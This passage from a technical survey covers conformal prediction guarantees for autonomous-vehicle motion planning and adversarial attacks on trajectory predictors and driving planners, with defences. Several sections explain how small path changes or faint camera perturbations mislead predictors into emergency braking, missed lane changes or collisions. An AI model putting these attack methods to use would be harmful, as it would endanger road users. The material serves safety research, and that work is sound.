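No refinement of the method removes the first problem entirely. According to *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019), exact coverage for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Intuitively, speeds and distances vary continuously, so the exact situation never recurs and there are no past errors from which to calibrate it. A method that guaranteed such coverage anyway would have to produce a trivial region, according to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*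 (2025). For a planner, that could mean the entire road.

A workable compromise is to calibrate separately for groups of situations, for example with one margin per junction. The guarantee then holds on average within each group, but each group needs its own data, and someone has to identify the groups that matter.

Chang and Ahmed's certificates for specific trajectories limit the probability that a trajectory is both certified and unsafe. This is a weaker guarantee than the same limit on the probability that a certified trajectory is unsafe. Using the single forecast, they could certify only 40.7 per cent of trajectories at a 5 per cent target. If the full 5 per cent of trajectories were both certified and unsafe, about 12 per cent of the certified trajectories would be unsafe. In the test, only one of the 150 drives had a false certificate, far fewer than the bound allows.

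### Covering the whole horizon

The recipe above gives each trajectory a single score, its largest error. Lindemann and colleagues instead score each time step separately and use the union bound, under which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. To keep the total at 10 per cent over 20 steps, each step's failure probability can be at most 0.5 per cent. This requires at least 199 calibration trajectories, compared with at least 9 for the maximum score.

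The union bound also overestimates the total failure probability, because a driver who strays from the forecast usually stays off it for several steps, and the bound counts each step as a new failure. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction*, keep the per-step failure probability fixed and let the total grow. With a 5 per cent failure probability at each of 20 checks, their bound on the total reaches 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing.

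The maximum score can make the planner keep too wide a margin at early steps. Errors grow with time, so the largest one usually comes at the end of the horizon, and the planner would have to keep that same margin half a second ahead. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) corrects for this by dividing each error by the largest training error at the same distance into the future, taking the maximum of these ratios, and scaling the result back into metres for each step.

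In their simulation of a robot among pedestrians, the target was 90 per cent. The regions built from the maximum score contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, and those built from the union bound contained 984. Both methods were more cautious than necessary, but the maximum score was closer to the target and gave tighter regions. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also uses a weighted maximum instead of the union bound, and chooses the weights by optimisation.

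### Margins that adapt while driving

If traffic changes, a margin calibrated last year may be wrong today. Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the margin while the car drives. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, apply it to planning with this rule:

next α = current α + γ(target α − e)

Here e is 1 if the last true position fell outside the region and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the current α by 0.009, which widens the region, and each hit raises it by 0.001. One miss balances nine hits, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10 per cent.

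The proof does not assume exchangeability. If the current α starts at 0.1, there are at most 0.1T + 11 misses in T steps for any sequence of errors. Over 1,000 steps, that is at most 111 misses.

This result is very general, but it doesn't determine when the misses occur. At ten updates per second, the region can fail about eleven times in a row, for more than a second, and still satisfy the bound. The misses could all fall in the few moments when another car cuts in. Dixit and colleagues' theorem also covers only forecasts one step ahead, although their planner uses longer ones.

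The bound requires an infinite region whenever the current α falls to zero. A planner cannot use an infinite region, so Dixit and colleagues cap it at the farthest the obstacle could physically move in one step. The method therefore needs an assumed limit on the obstacle's motion, as worst-case guarantees do.

Liang and colleagues combine both kinds of calibration. Their local planner compares recent errors with the calibration errors and switches to an adaptive rule if the two differ too much. After the switch, it guarantees only average coverage over time.

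### When no trajectory keeps the margin

All these guarantees hold only if a trajectory that respects the margins exists. A planner is recursively feasible if having a solution at the start ensures one at every later step. Lindemann and colleagues assume a solution at each step rather than proving it, and this assumption can easily fail. In Dixit and colleagues' simulations of a drone dodging a frisbee, the planning problem stayed solvable in only 83.8 per cent of flights at one setting and 80.9 per cent at another. When the problem stayed solvable, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99.2 per cent of the time. Dixit and colleagues attribute the unsolvable cases to sudden jumps in the size of the regions when γ is too large.

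A planner can also lose its solution even with a fixed calibration, because each new forecast moves the regions and may put a previously clear goal inside one. Liang and colleagues try to avoid this by accepting lower confidence for later times, which keeps more trajectories available but weakens the bound.

Stamouli and colleagues improve on this by keeping the old forecasts. They calibrate the forecast regions so that, with 90 per cent probability, every region computed at any step contains the pedestrian at the time it refers to. If they all do, the pedestrian is where the regions for that time overlap, and any position outside even one of them is safe. A new forecast can therefore shrink the forbidden area but never enlarge it. The rest of the previous plan is still allowed, so the planner always has a solution if it had one at the start.

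In a simulated comparison, Lindemann and colleagues' planner no longer had a solution at the second step, when a new region covered the robot's goal, while the new planner still had one. The proof applies to a mission with a fixed end, here 20 steps of an eighth of a second each. In an ordinary drive, the planning horizon keeps moving forward and the old plan does not cover the added time, so a road car would still need a fallback manoeuvre.

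### Calibrating what a vehicle can do

A circle around a forecast position may include places the car could not reach. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by calibrating the predicted acceleration and turning rate rather than the position. They first estimate a range of errors from the predictor's uncertainty, then widen or narrow it with an adaptive method. They then compute everywhere the car could go given the resulting range of accelerations and turning rates.

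These calibrated reachable sets differ from the worst-case sets used in set-based prediction. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that a conformal set can contain the future with the stated probability without being close to the full reachable set. For example, a driver who brakes harder than the calibrated range can leave the set without exceeding any physical limit.

Muthali and colleagues aimed to predict regions that would simultaneously cover the three nearest road users with 95 per cent probability. On 100 scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset, coverage was between 96.2 and 98.5 per cent at every prediction step. Coverage for a competing method without conformal calibration fell to 81.6 per cent at one step. But the calibrated regions grew quickly, from an average of 39 square metres half a second ahead to 3,713 square metres three seconds ahead, which is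 the area of a circle with a radius of 34 metres.

In 200 simulated scenes built from Waymo data, their planner had no collisions and travelled 54 per cent of the distance to its goal on average. The theory is weaker than these results because it assumes that road users act independently of each other given the past, and it guarantees the target coverage only in the long run, whereas each nuScenes scene allowed 13 seconds for calibration.

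### Filtering a learned controller

Prediction regions can also correct a controller that was trained without them. *Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) adds a safety filter, which replaces proposed actions that would be unsafe, to a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The filter is a second neural network that learns to follow the controller's intended path as closely as it can while staying out of the prediction regions.

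In 1,000 simulated runs among four other moving agents, the filter cut collisions from 49 to 10 and raised the average time to the goal only slightly, from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. The guarantee may not explain this improvement. The network learned to avoid the regions through penalties, so nothing ensures that it will avoid them in a new situation, and Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only under idealised assumptions.

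The researchers also collected only 1,000 calibration trajectories, which is too few. They accepted a failure probability of 1 per cent and divided it over 80 steps, and the union-bound formula then requires at least 7,999 trajectories for a finite margin.

### When the forecast depends on the plan

In Lindemann and colleagues' method, the forecast of other road users does not depend on what the ego vehicle does, so the planner can use the same prediction region for every trajectory it considers. It cannot do this when the uncertain quantity is the ego vehicle's own motion, because each candidate plan then has its own forecast and error.

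*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a planner that parks vehicles using overhead camera images. A learned model predicts how the vehicle will move under each candidate plan, and conformal prediction puts a tube around the predicted motion. Each calibration sample's score is the largest scaled error in position or heading over the horizon. With 1,000 calibration samples and α = 0.05, the 951st smallest score sets the tube's width. The planner keeps an action only if the vehicle could then brake to a stop with the whole tube clear of obstacles.

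In 288 parking trials, the vehicle never hit an obstacle, left the permitted area or jackknifed. It parked successfully in 84.4 per cent of trials with a car, 82.3 per cent with a tractor and trailer, and 99.0 per cent with a car in a photorealistic scene. Without the safety check, 34.4 per cent of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. When the researchers kept the check but removed the tubes, some trials in the two simpler settings were again unsafe, so calibration also contributed to safety.

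Kim and colleagues state that coverage is "not simultaneous over all candidates". For the tractor and trailer, the planner samples 3,840 candidates over six rounds of 640. If each had the permitted 5 per cent chance of leaving its tube, an average of about 190 would leave. Because the planner selects plans that appear safe and efficient, it may favour those whose forecasts are too optimistic. The 95 per cent guarantee applies to the chosen plan only if that plan is exchangeable with the calibration samples, which came from recorded driving rather than from the planner's own choices. The guarantee also assumes that the vehicle carries out the plan without replanning, but in the trials it replanned after every 0.2-second block.

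Chang and Ahmed address the selection problem by calibrating after selection. They fix the whole planner, including how it chooses a trajectory, run it on the calibration drives and score only the trajectory it picks. Any tendency to pick optimistic forecasts then shows up in the scores and widens the margin. However, a developer who changes any part of the planner has to calibrate again. Chang and Ahmed also claim no guarantee for a car that keeps replanning, because each choice affects the situations it meets next. To cover that case, they would have to calibrate on complete drives under the planner's control.

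## Attacks that mislead the trajectory predictor

Conformal prediction sets its margins from the errors a trajectory predictor makes in ordinary traffic. Research since 2022 suggests that another driver can greatly increase those errors by changing their path slightly, often by less than a metre.

### A search for the worst small change

Such an attack is an optimisation problem. Let x be a vehicle's recent path, y the path it will really take next, and f the predictor. The attacker looks for the change δ to the recent path that makes the forecast as wrong as possible:

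maximise D(f(x + δ), y), provided that

- no position in x + δ is more than d metres from the original one, and
- a real car could drive x + δ.

Here d is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker can make. D is usually the average displacement error, the average distance between predicted and true positions over the horizon. An attacker who wants a particular effect can measure only the error in one direction, such as sideways to fake a lane change or backward to fake braking.

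Without the two limits, the problem would be trivial, because any predictor would correctly change its forecast if a car swerved into the next lane. The attack is interesting only if the car still appears to be doing what it was doing before.

Small changes in a car's position can cause large errors in its predicted path. Suppose a crude predictor records the hatchback's position every half second and extends the line through the last two positions. If the hatchback is 0.2 metres further right than expected at the latest position, it seems to be moving right at 0.4 metres per second. The predictor then puts it 1.4 metres to the right after three seconds and 3.4 metres after eight, which is almost a full lane.

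Some neural networks rely heavily on a vehicle's latest position and velocity, even though they also use earlier data. In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) altered the inputs of two well-known predictors, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, one at a time. The predictions were sensitive almost entirely to the most recent position and velocity. Trajectron++ starts its model of the vehicle's motion from these values, and AgentFormer uses them to place its forecast on the map, so any error in them carries through to the forecast.

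### The founding study

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked the predictors GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++. They used 100 scenarios from each of two city datasets (Apolloscape and nuScenes) and one highway dataset (NGSIM). They limited the perturbation to 1 metre because a car 1.7 metres wide, in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane, has 1 metre to spare on each side. They also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average.

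Across all models and datasets, the average displacement error rose by 167 per cent. In 62.2 per cent of attacks, the forecast shifted by an average of more than 1.85 metres, which is half the width of a lane. Zhang and colleagues chose this threshold because a shift that large probably puts the last predicted position in a different lane. However, the 62.2 per cent appears to include forward and backward shifts, for which half a lane's width is not a meaningful threshold.

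The average also combines very different results. On Apolloscape, the error of GRIP++ rose from 1.97 to 7.14 metres. On NGSIM it rose only from 7.29 to 9.24 metres, so the predictor's error was already higher in normal highway traffic than under attack in the city. The limits on the attacker's motion may explain part of this difference, because they came from the data and allowed the attacker to accelerate or brake at up to 9.9 m/s² on Apolloscape but only 1.5 m/s² on NGSIM.

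A smaller budget weakened the attack but did not stop it. On Apolloscape, a 1-metre budget raised the error by 239 per cent, and a 0.2-metre budget still raised it by 86 per cent. A car that moves 0.2 metres within its lane is unlikely to attract attention.

A planner receives new forecasts several times a second, so a single false forecast may be replaced before the car has responded much. Sustaining the attack was harder than misleading one forecast. When Zhang and colleagues attacked every forecast over three seconds on Apolloscape, the error rose by 142 per cent, compared with 239 per cent for a single forecast, and the share of shifts larger than half a lane fell from 53.6 to 22 per cent. Each position was used in several successive forecasts, first as the latest point and then as an older one, so the attacker could no longer choose the best path for each forecast separately.

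Accuracy in normal traffic was a poor guide to robustness. Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three on normal data, but FQA made smaller errors under attack on two of the datasets. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes earlier in the path have little effect on it. Giving Trajectron++ a map cut its error under attack by 31 per cent, presumably because an attacker's driving cannot change where the lanes are.

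### Could a car drive it?

An attack that takes its limits from a dataset can still produce paths that a car cannot drive. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) tested the earlier attack on nuScenes and found that 9 to 14 per cent of its paths required sharper turns than a vehicle can make. When they imposed proper vehicle limits on the attack, it almost stopped working. It raised the error of AgentFormer with a map from 1.83 to only 1.88 metres, compared with 2.34 metres without those limits.

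This weak result came from a poor search rather than a robust predictor. In its next experiment, *AdvDO* searched over acceleration and steering instead of positions, so that its paths respected a model of vehicle motion, and the error rose to 3.39 metres. Five licensed drivers looked at 50 of the new paths and judged that about two of them, on average, broke traffic rules.

Most attacks compare the forecast for the altered path with y, the true future of the car on its original path. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, point out that a car on the altered path might be unable to reach that future. Some of the measured error could therefore come from correct forecasts for a car that really has changed course. Their own tests use attacks that rule this out, and most leading predictors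 still do noticeably worse under them.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker drives the planned path exactly, perhaps with software controlling the car. The attacker must also compute the path in advance, which means guessing how the surrounding traffic will move. In 75 scenarios, attacks based on such guesses still produced 95 per cent of the error of attacks based on perfect knowledge of future traffic.

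### What the attacker has to know

The strongest attacks assume full access to the predictor's internals, which a stranger on the road would not have. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who could only submit paths and read the forecasts did about as well. When they tried paths designed for one predictor on another, about 90 per cent still raised the error. Paths designed for the other two models kept more than 60 per cent of their effect when used against FQA, but only about 16 per cent against Trajectron++.

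*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires even less knowledge of the predictor. The attacker learns only whether the forecast has shifted far enough to count as a false manoeuvre, with thresholds of 2 metres sideways and 3 metres forwards or backwards. With up to 1,000 queries per scenario, the attack succeeded in 76 to 81 per cent of cases against GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without a map, and in 41 per cent against Trajectron++ with one. When the aim was only to make the forecast less accurate, the average error grew by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2.

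These numbers are worrying for anyone relying on secrecy to protect a predictor. But a passing self-driving car doesn't show an attacker whether its forecast has crossed a threshold, let alone do so 1,000 times for the same scene. The attacker would need a copy of the predictor to practise on, or a similar predictor and an attack that happens to transfer from it to the real one.

### From prediction error to harm

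A large prediction error may be harmless if it concerns a car two lanes away that does not affect the plan, or if the planner replans before the error matters. *AdvDO* includes a measure that weights each error by its influence on the ego vehicle's plan. For AgentFormer with a map, the attack raised the unweighted error by 85 per cent and the weighted error by 49 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues examined how one attack would affect the planner. A car drives alongside the ego vehicle and stays in its lane, never more than half a metre from its normal path. For three forecasts in a row, the trajectory predictor GRIP++ wrongly predicts that the car will cut across the ego vehicle's path. The planning rules of Baidu's driving software Apollo would then have the ego vehicle stop behind the predicted crossing point, which requires a deceleration of 12 m/s². Most cars can't brake that hard, so the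 figure is best read as full emergency braking, which creates a risk that a following vehicle will hit the ego vehicle from behind.

In another of their examples, the attacker hides a real lane change, and the ego vehicle learns of it 2.5 seconds late. At the closing speed of 2 metres per second in the earlier hatchback example, the ego vehicle would lose 5 metres of its 20-metre gap in that time. Hiding a real lane change seems a more serious threat than faking one, since a false alarm at least makes the ego vehicle slow down. Zhang and colleagues also made Apollo 6.0 brake for a fake lane change in a simulator.

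Gibson and colleagues fed altered inputs to Trajectron++ and passed its forecasts to a simple planner. In a recorded scene, the ego vehicle follows another car at 17.6 metres per second. When they set the other car's latest velocity to zero, the planner produced a plan to stop abruptly. Altering the map image had the same effect. The attacker has to change data inside the ego vehicle or data being sent to it, because a driver cannot make a car's measured velocity zero without stopping.

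The experiment shows that a false forecast affects the plan, but it doesn't show what a real car would do next. The planned positions don't move for the first three steps, so the plan has the car stop instantly. This is possible only because the planner sets no limit on braking. The map change was also far larger than the undetectable ones the paper describes elsewhere.

To find out, researchers have to use closed-loop tests, in which the simulated car drives its plan, observes the result and plans again. *AdvDO* compares testing with and without this feedback on 150 scenes with two planners. One follows rules and keeps to the middle of the lane, and the other repeatedly optimises its path over a short horizon.

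| Outcome under attack, out of 150 scenes | One six-second plan | New plan every half second |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collisions, optimising planner | 10 | 7 |
| Off the road, optimising planner | 43 | 23 |

Replanning prevented roughly half of the rule-based planner's collisions and roughly half of the other planner's departures from the road, so an open-loop test would have overstated the harm. The closed-loop figures may still be too high, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react. When the ego vehicle braked for a fake manoeuvre, the car behind drove into it, but a human driver might have stopped.

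In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let the attacker and the surrounding vehicles respond to the ego vehicle. The attacker cuts in or brakes hard, in ways that are plausible under a model trained on real traffic, rather than trying to fool a predictor. The planners they tested mostly braked late instead of steering clear early, and the planner that scored better in normal traffic lost more of its performance. Measuring open-loop prediction error would not have revealed either finding.

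All of these planner tests used recorded data or simulation rather than a real vehicle. They leave out the attacker's steering errors, as well as the sensor noise and tracking delays that could keep a subtle path from misleading the predictor.

### Planners that score candidate trajectories

Some end-to-end planners work without a separate forecast. They turn camera images into internal features, use these to score a fixed list of candidate trajectories, and follow the one with the highest score. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on four such planners, called DERAIL. It makes faint changes to the front camera's image, at most about 3 per cent of the brightness range per pixel, so that an unsafe candidate gets the highest score.

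The attack was tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives in which other road users do not react. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the ego vehicle was at fault for a collision. The generic attack had the same image budget but was designed to maximise the planner's training error instead of choosing a dangerous trajectory.

| Planner | No attack | Generic attack | DERAIL |
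|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 21.0% | 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 17.9% | 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 30.8% | 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 7.5% | 25.8% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence that an attack can increase error without increasing harm. The generic attack lowered the overall driving score of GTRS-Dense by 16 per cent but caused no additional collisions, whereas DERAIL more than tripled the number of collisions. A planner that passes a test against generic attacks can therefore still be easy to crash with another kind of attack.

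The attack succeeded against GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense even though both include collision risk when they score candidate trajectories. Neural networks compute these collision scores from the same altered image features. Unlike Pek and Althoff's safety layer, none of the four planners checks the selected trajectory against geometry or physical limits. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding such a check.

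DERAIL needs full knowledge of the planner and access to the camera feed. The researchers also simulated a printed patch on other vehicles, which is a more plausible attack for an outsider but was much weaker. Over the full set of drives, collisions rose from 1.3 to 13.6 per cent for DiffusionDrive, but only from 9.3 to 10.7 per cent for GTRS-DP. The patch was also conspicuous, covering half of the other vehicle's outline.

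### Defences and their price

A defence has to work under attack without making the predictor worse on normal inputs, which are nearly all of the inputs it receives. The table shows both effects as changes in average prediction error. The rows use different models, data and budgets, so they show the trade-offs but can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Under attack | Normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
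| Training on randomly altered, smoothed paths (Zhang and colleagues) | −26% | +11% |
| Smoothing every path on the road (Zhang and colleagues) | −13% | +28% |
| Smoothing only paths that a detector flags (Zhang and colleagues) | −12% | +6% |
| Averaging over noisy copies, ADAPT, roundabouts (Schumann and colleagues) | −24% | −8% |
| Averaging over noisy copies, Trajectron++, roundabouts (Schumann and colleagues) | −83% | +224% |

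Smoothing works because attack paths tend to change acceleration often, which is rare in normal driving. The same pattern makes them detectable. The better of two detectors measures how much a vehicle's acceleration varies. It caught 88 per cent of attack paths but also flagged 27 per cent of normal ones. That false alarm rate is too high for use on the road, because if one path in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 300 would be real.

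Schumann and colleagues average 20 forecasts, each from a copy of the recent path with random noise added. The noise disrupts the precise path that the attack depends on. ADAPT became slightly more accurate even without an attack. When the researchers also trained Trajectron++ with noise, its error at roundabouts without an attack tripled from a very low 0.12 metres to 0.38 metres, but its error under attack fell from 6.3 to 1.1 metres. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, which nobody knows.

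Adversarial training has the best published balance between robustness and normal accuracy. The developer attacks the predictor throughout training and teaches it to forecast correctly despite the attacks. A naive version harms normal performance, because the predictor learns to rely less on the recent path and more on typical behaviour. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counters this by mixing in unaltered data, penalising large changes in the network's internal summary of the path, and adding realistic artificial trajectories. When attacks could shift the recent path by up to 0.5 metres, the method cut AgentFormer's error under attack by 46 per cent, from 5.09 to 2.73 metres, while its normal error rose by 3 per cent, from 1.86 to 1.91 metres. In tests with a planner, the original model led to 10 collisions under attack and the retrained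 one to none.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the error counts only the best of AgentFormer's five forecasts, and a planner cannot know which one is best. The loss of accuracy in normal traffic can also be larger. When *AdvDO* trained AgentFormer against its own drivable attacks, the share of forecasts that missed the true path in normal traffic rose from 28.2 to 35.1 per cent.

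### What a certified predictor certifies

All these defences have been tested only against attacks that researchers thought of, whereas a certificate covers every change up to a stated size. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a certificate for pedestrian trajectory predictors, using the same idea of adding noise.

They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the recorded past, many times over, and count how often the forecast stays within a chosen distance of the true future. Let p be that share, reduced a little to allow for sampling error. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

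R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.4 metres and p = 97.7 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.8 metres. The reason is geometric. An attacker who changes the past by R moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by R/σ standard deviations, here two. In the worst case that lowers the share of acceptable forecasts from 97.7 per cent to 50, and never below.

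The certificate guarantees that, for any change of combined size R or less, at least half of the noisy copies still give an acceptable forecast. This guarantee is narrow. For one pedestrian in the tests, the largest certified radius was 0.73 metres. Because R limits the combined change, this allows a shift of only 0.26 metres if the attacker moves all eight past positions equally. Two of the four predictors reached this radius when the acceptable average error was 2 metres, which can be enough to place a pedestrian on the road instead of the pavement. The other two got no certificate at that threshold.

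The calculation also requires the true future trajectory, so a developer can use it to certify a predictor's performance on recorded cases, but the car cannot use it to certify a forecast it is about to act on. The version that covers only the best of 20 forecasts also uses the true trajectory to identify the best one.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) takes an approach that suits a planner better, because it bounds how far the smoothed forecast itself can move when the input changes by up to a set amount. A planner could in principle avoid everything inside those bounds. The bounds limit the attacker's influence on the forecast, but they do not guarantee that the forecast was accurate before the attack. Adding more noise tightens the bounds but makes the forecast less accurate. In the extreme case of unlimited noise, the bounds are as tight as possible because the predictor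 gives the same forecast whatever the pedestrian does.

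## What a perturbed prediction does to a guarantee

If there is a known limit on how far an attack can move a forecast, the planner can add that distance to its conformal margin. The enlarged region still contains the other car's true path with the stated probability, but it may leave the ego vehicle nowhere to drive.

### Adding the attack to the margin

Let q be the margin that conformal prediction computes from ordinary traffic (called C in the earlier recipe), and let s be the prediction error on a new trip without an attack. Then s is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose an attack can raise the error on any trip by at most M metres. Whenever s is at most q, it follows that:

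attacked error ≤ s + M ≤ q + M

A region of radius q + M therefore contains the true path with probability at least 1 − α, whether or not anyone attacks. Researchers call this approach adversarially robust conformal prediction. It works against any search method the attacker uses, provided the trip would have been exchangeable with the calibration trips without the attack. If the attacker is the hatchback's own driver, M must also include any change in the hatchback's actual path.

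Without the enlargement, if an attacker can add the full M to s on every trip, the region covers only the trips where s was at most q − M before the attack. If M is larger than q, it covers none. For example, when q is 1.5 metres, an attack that adds 1.6 metres puts the hatchback outside the region even if the forecast would otherwise have been perfect.

A single M for all trips can make the margin larger than necessary, because some forecasts are much easier to disturb than others. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method that avoids this. For each calibration case, the developer computes the largest error that any allowed attack could cause, then sets the margin from those worst-case errors. The usual ranking argument applies directly to these errors, and the car does no extra computation on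 the road. If only a few trips have easily disturbed forecasts, the margin can be much smaller than q + M.

### When only a few trips are attacked

Suppose an attacker picks 1 per cent of trips at random and destroys coverage on all of them. With α = 0.1, average coverage is still at least 0.99 × 90 per cent, or 89.1 per cent. An attacker who picks only trips that the region would otherwise have covered can bring the average down to 89 per cent, but no lower. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that if a given share of cases can change arbitrarily, coverage falls by at most that share.

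The failure therefore barely shows in the average. A developer checking 1,000 trips would expect about 109 misses instead of 100, and chance alone makes that count vary by nine or ten. The log would look normal even though the region failed on all ten attacked trips.

To correct for this kind of shift, the method takes a higher percentile of the calibration errors, here roughly the 91st instead of the 90th. This restores average coverage to 90 per cent, but only by covering more of the ordinary trips, and the attacked trips can still all fail. Once attacks reach 10 per cent of trips, the required margin is infinite.

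Enlarging the region to q + M is better because it also protects attacked trips. But the 90 per cent is still an average, and an attacker who can tell which forecasts will be poor anyway could attack only those trips.

### Sensitivity and the size of the region

M depends on the perturbation budget and on the predictor's sensitivity, meaning how many metres the forecast moves per metre of change in the input:

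M = sensitivity × budget

The crude predictor from the previous section, which draws a line through the hatchback's last two positions half a second apart, shows how large the sensitivity can be. It forecasts the position two seconds ahead by adding four times the last half-second's movement to the latest position. If an attacker moves the latest position 0.2 metres to the right and the one before it 0.2 metres to the left, the forecast moves by 0.2 + 4 × 0.4 = 1.8 metres. The sensitivity is therefore 9, and it rises to 33 for a forecast eight seconds ahead.

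In the overtaking example, the two cars pass with 1.7 metres between them and q is 1.5 metres. A budget of 0.2 metres makes q + M equal to 3.3 metres. To keep that distance, the ego vehicle would have to drive with its side 0.75 metres outside its own lane. It can overtake normally only if M is at most 0.2 metres, which limits the attacker's budget to about 2 centimetres. Ordinary measurement error can easily exceed that.

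Neural networks have this problem too. In the attacks on the predictor GRIP++ described earlier, a 1-metre budget raised the average error by about 5 metres, so the sensitivity was at least 5. Even with a budget of 0.2 metres, a sensitivity of 5 would give a region of 2.5 metres, which is too wide for overtaking. Such experiments also provide only a lower limit on M, because a better attack might increase the error more, while the proof requires an upper limit.

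One way to get an upper bound is to analyse the network mathematically, but according to Massena and colleagues the computation grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, and the resulting bounds are often loose. Averaging over noisy copies of the input, as in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, also gives a bound, but the car then has to run the predictor many times for each forecast. Massena and colleagues prefer networks designed to limit their sensitivity to input changes. On image classification, these networks gave smaller prediction sets than earlier robust methods and took almost no extra computing time.

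Such tight limits are unlikely to suit trajectory prediction. If the hatchback really drifts 0.2 metres in half a second and continues at the same rate, it will be 0.8 metres further over two seconds later. A predictor whose output could move no more than its input would miss most of that movement. Accurate prediction requires some sensitivity to the input, so reducing M tends to increase q.

The size of this effect depends on the model. In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues smoothed four pedestrian predictors with noise of 1 metre standard deviation. MemoNet's average error rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres and AgentFormer's from 0.28 to 0.41, while Trajectron++'s fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.26. These figures count only the best of 20 forecasts, but they suggest that some predictors can become less sensitive with little loss of accuracy.

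### When the ego vehicle causes the shift

Prediction errors can change even when nobody attacks, because other road users react to the ego vehicle. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait if the car speeds up. Calibration data collected under one driving plan are then not exchangeable with data from another.

This creates a circular dependency, because the plan depends on the margin, the margin depends on the errors in predicting the pedestrian, and those errors depend on the plan. If the developer recalibrates and updates the plan, the new plan changes the pedestrian's behaviour again.

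In *SPARC*, an early response, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained and calibrated their predictor on the joint movements of the car and the pedestrian, so it can learn that people move away faster as a car gets closer. The proof still assumes that new drives are exchangeable with the calibration drives, but a new controller may bring the car into situations that were rare in the calibration data.

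*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) treats the change of plan as if it were an attack. It assumes that a change in the car's controls can move the pedestrian's path by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This gives an M for every update, so the derivation above applies.

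The method works in episodes. In each one, the car runs the same plan many times with a margin r, and the researchers compute q from the errors they observe. The next margin has to be at least q + M, but M depends on the next plan, which depends on the next margin. To solve this, they introduce κ, the largest amount by which the prediction error can grow per metre of change in the margin. If κ is less than 1, the smallest safe choice is:

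- next r = (q + κr) / (1 + κ), if q is at most r
- next r = (q − κr) / (1 − κ), if q is larger than r

For example, suppose the car has kept a margin of 2 metres, 0.8 metres would have been enough in the latest runs, and κ is 0.5. The rule gives a new margin of (0.8 + 1) / 1.5 = 1.2 metres. This is safe because the margin changes by 0.8 metres, which can add at most 0.4 metres to the error, bringing it to 1.2 metres. Going straight to 0.8 metres would be unsafe because the change of 1.2 metres could add as much as 0.6 metres, bringing the error to 1.4 metres.

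The first margin must already be safe, so the method starts with a very wide one and shrinks it. The guarantee then holds in every episode, provided the planner can find a plan that keeps the margin. The region contains the pedestrian's path with at least 90 per cent probability, and this bound holds with 95 per cent confidence over the calibration data. With 1,000 runs, reaching that confidence requires using the 939th smallest error instead of roughly the 900th.

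### The car and the pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a pedestrian walks in a straight line but moves away when the car comes near. They deliberately gave the car a predictor that ignores this reaction. Each episode had 1,000 runs of 50 time steps, and the target was 90 per cent coverage.

With the correction, the margin shrank from its wide starting value to about 0.78 (the simulation has no stated units, but metres fit the numbers). Coverage stayed at the target throughout, and the car drove more efficiently as the margin shrank. When the researchers recalibrated after each episode without M, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the margin had settled. This probably happened because the car at first kept so far away that the pedestrian hardly reacted, so the measured errors were small. The new margin, calculated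 from those errors, let the car pass much closer, and the pedestrian's reaction then took them out of the region.

Two methods that never updated their calibration did even worse. They kept a margin of about 0.54 and lost nearly all coverage. The car reached its goal at a lower cost, however, so a developer who looked only at driving performance would have preferred them.

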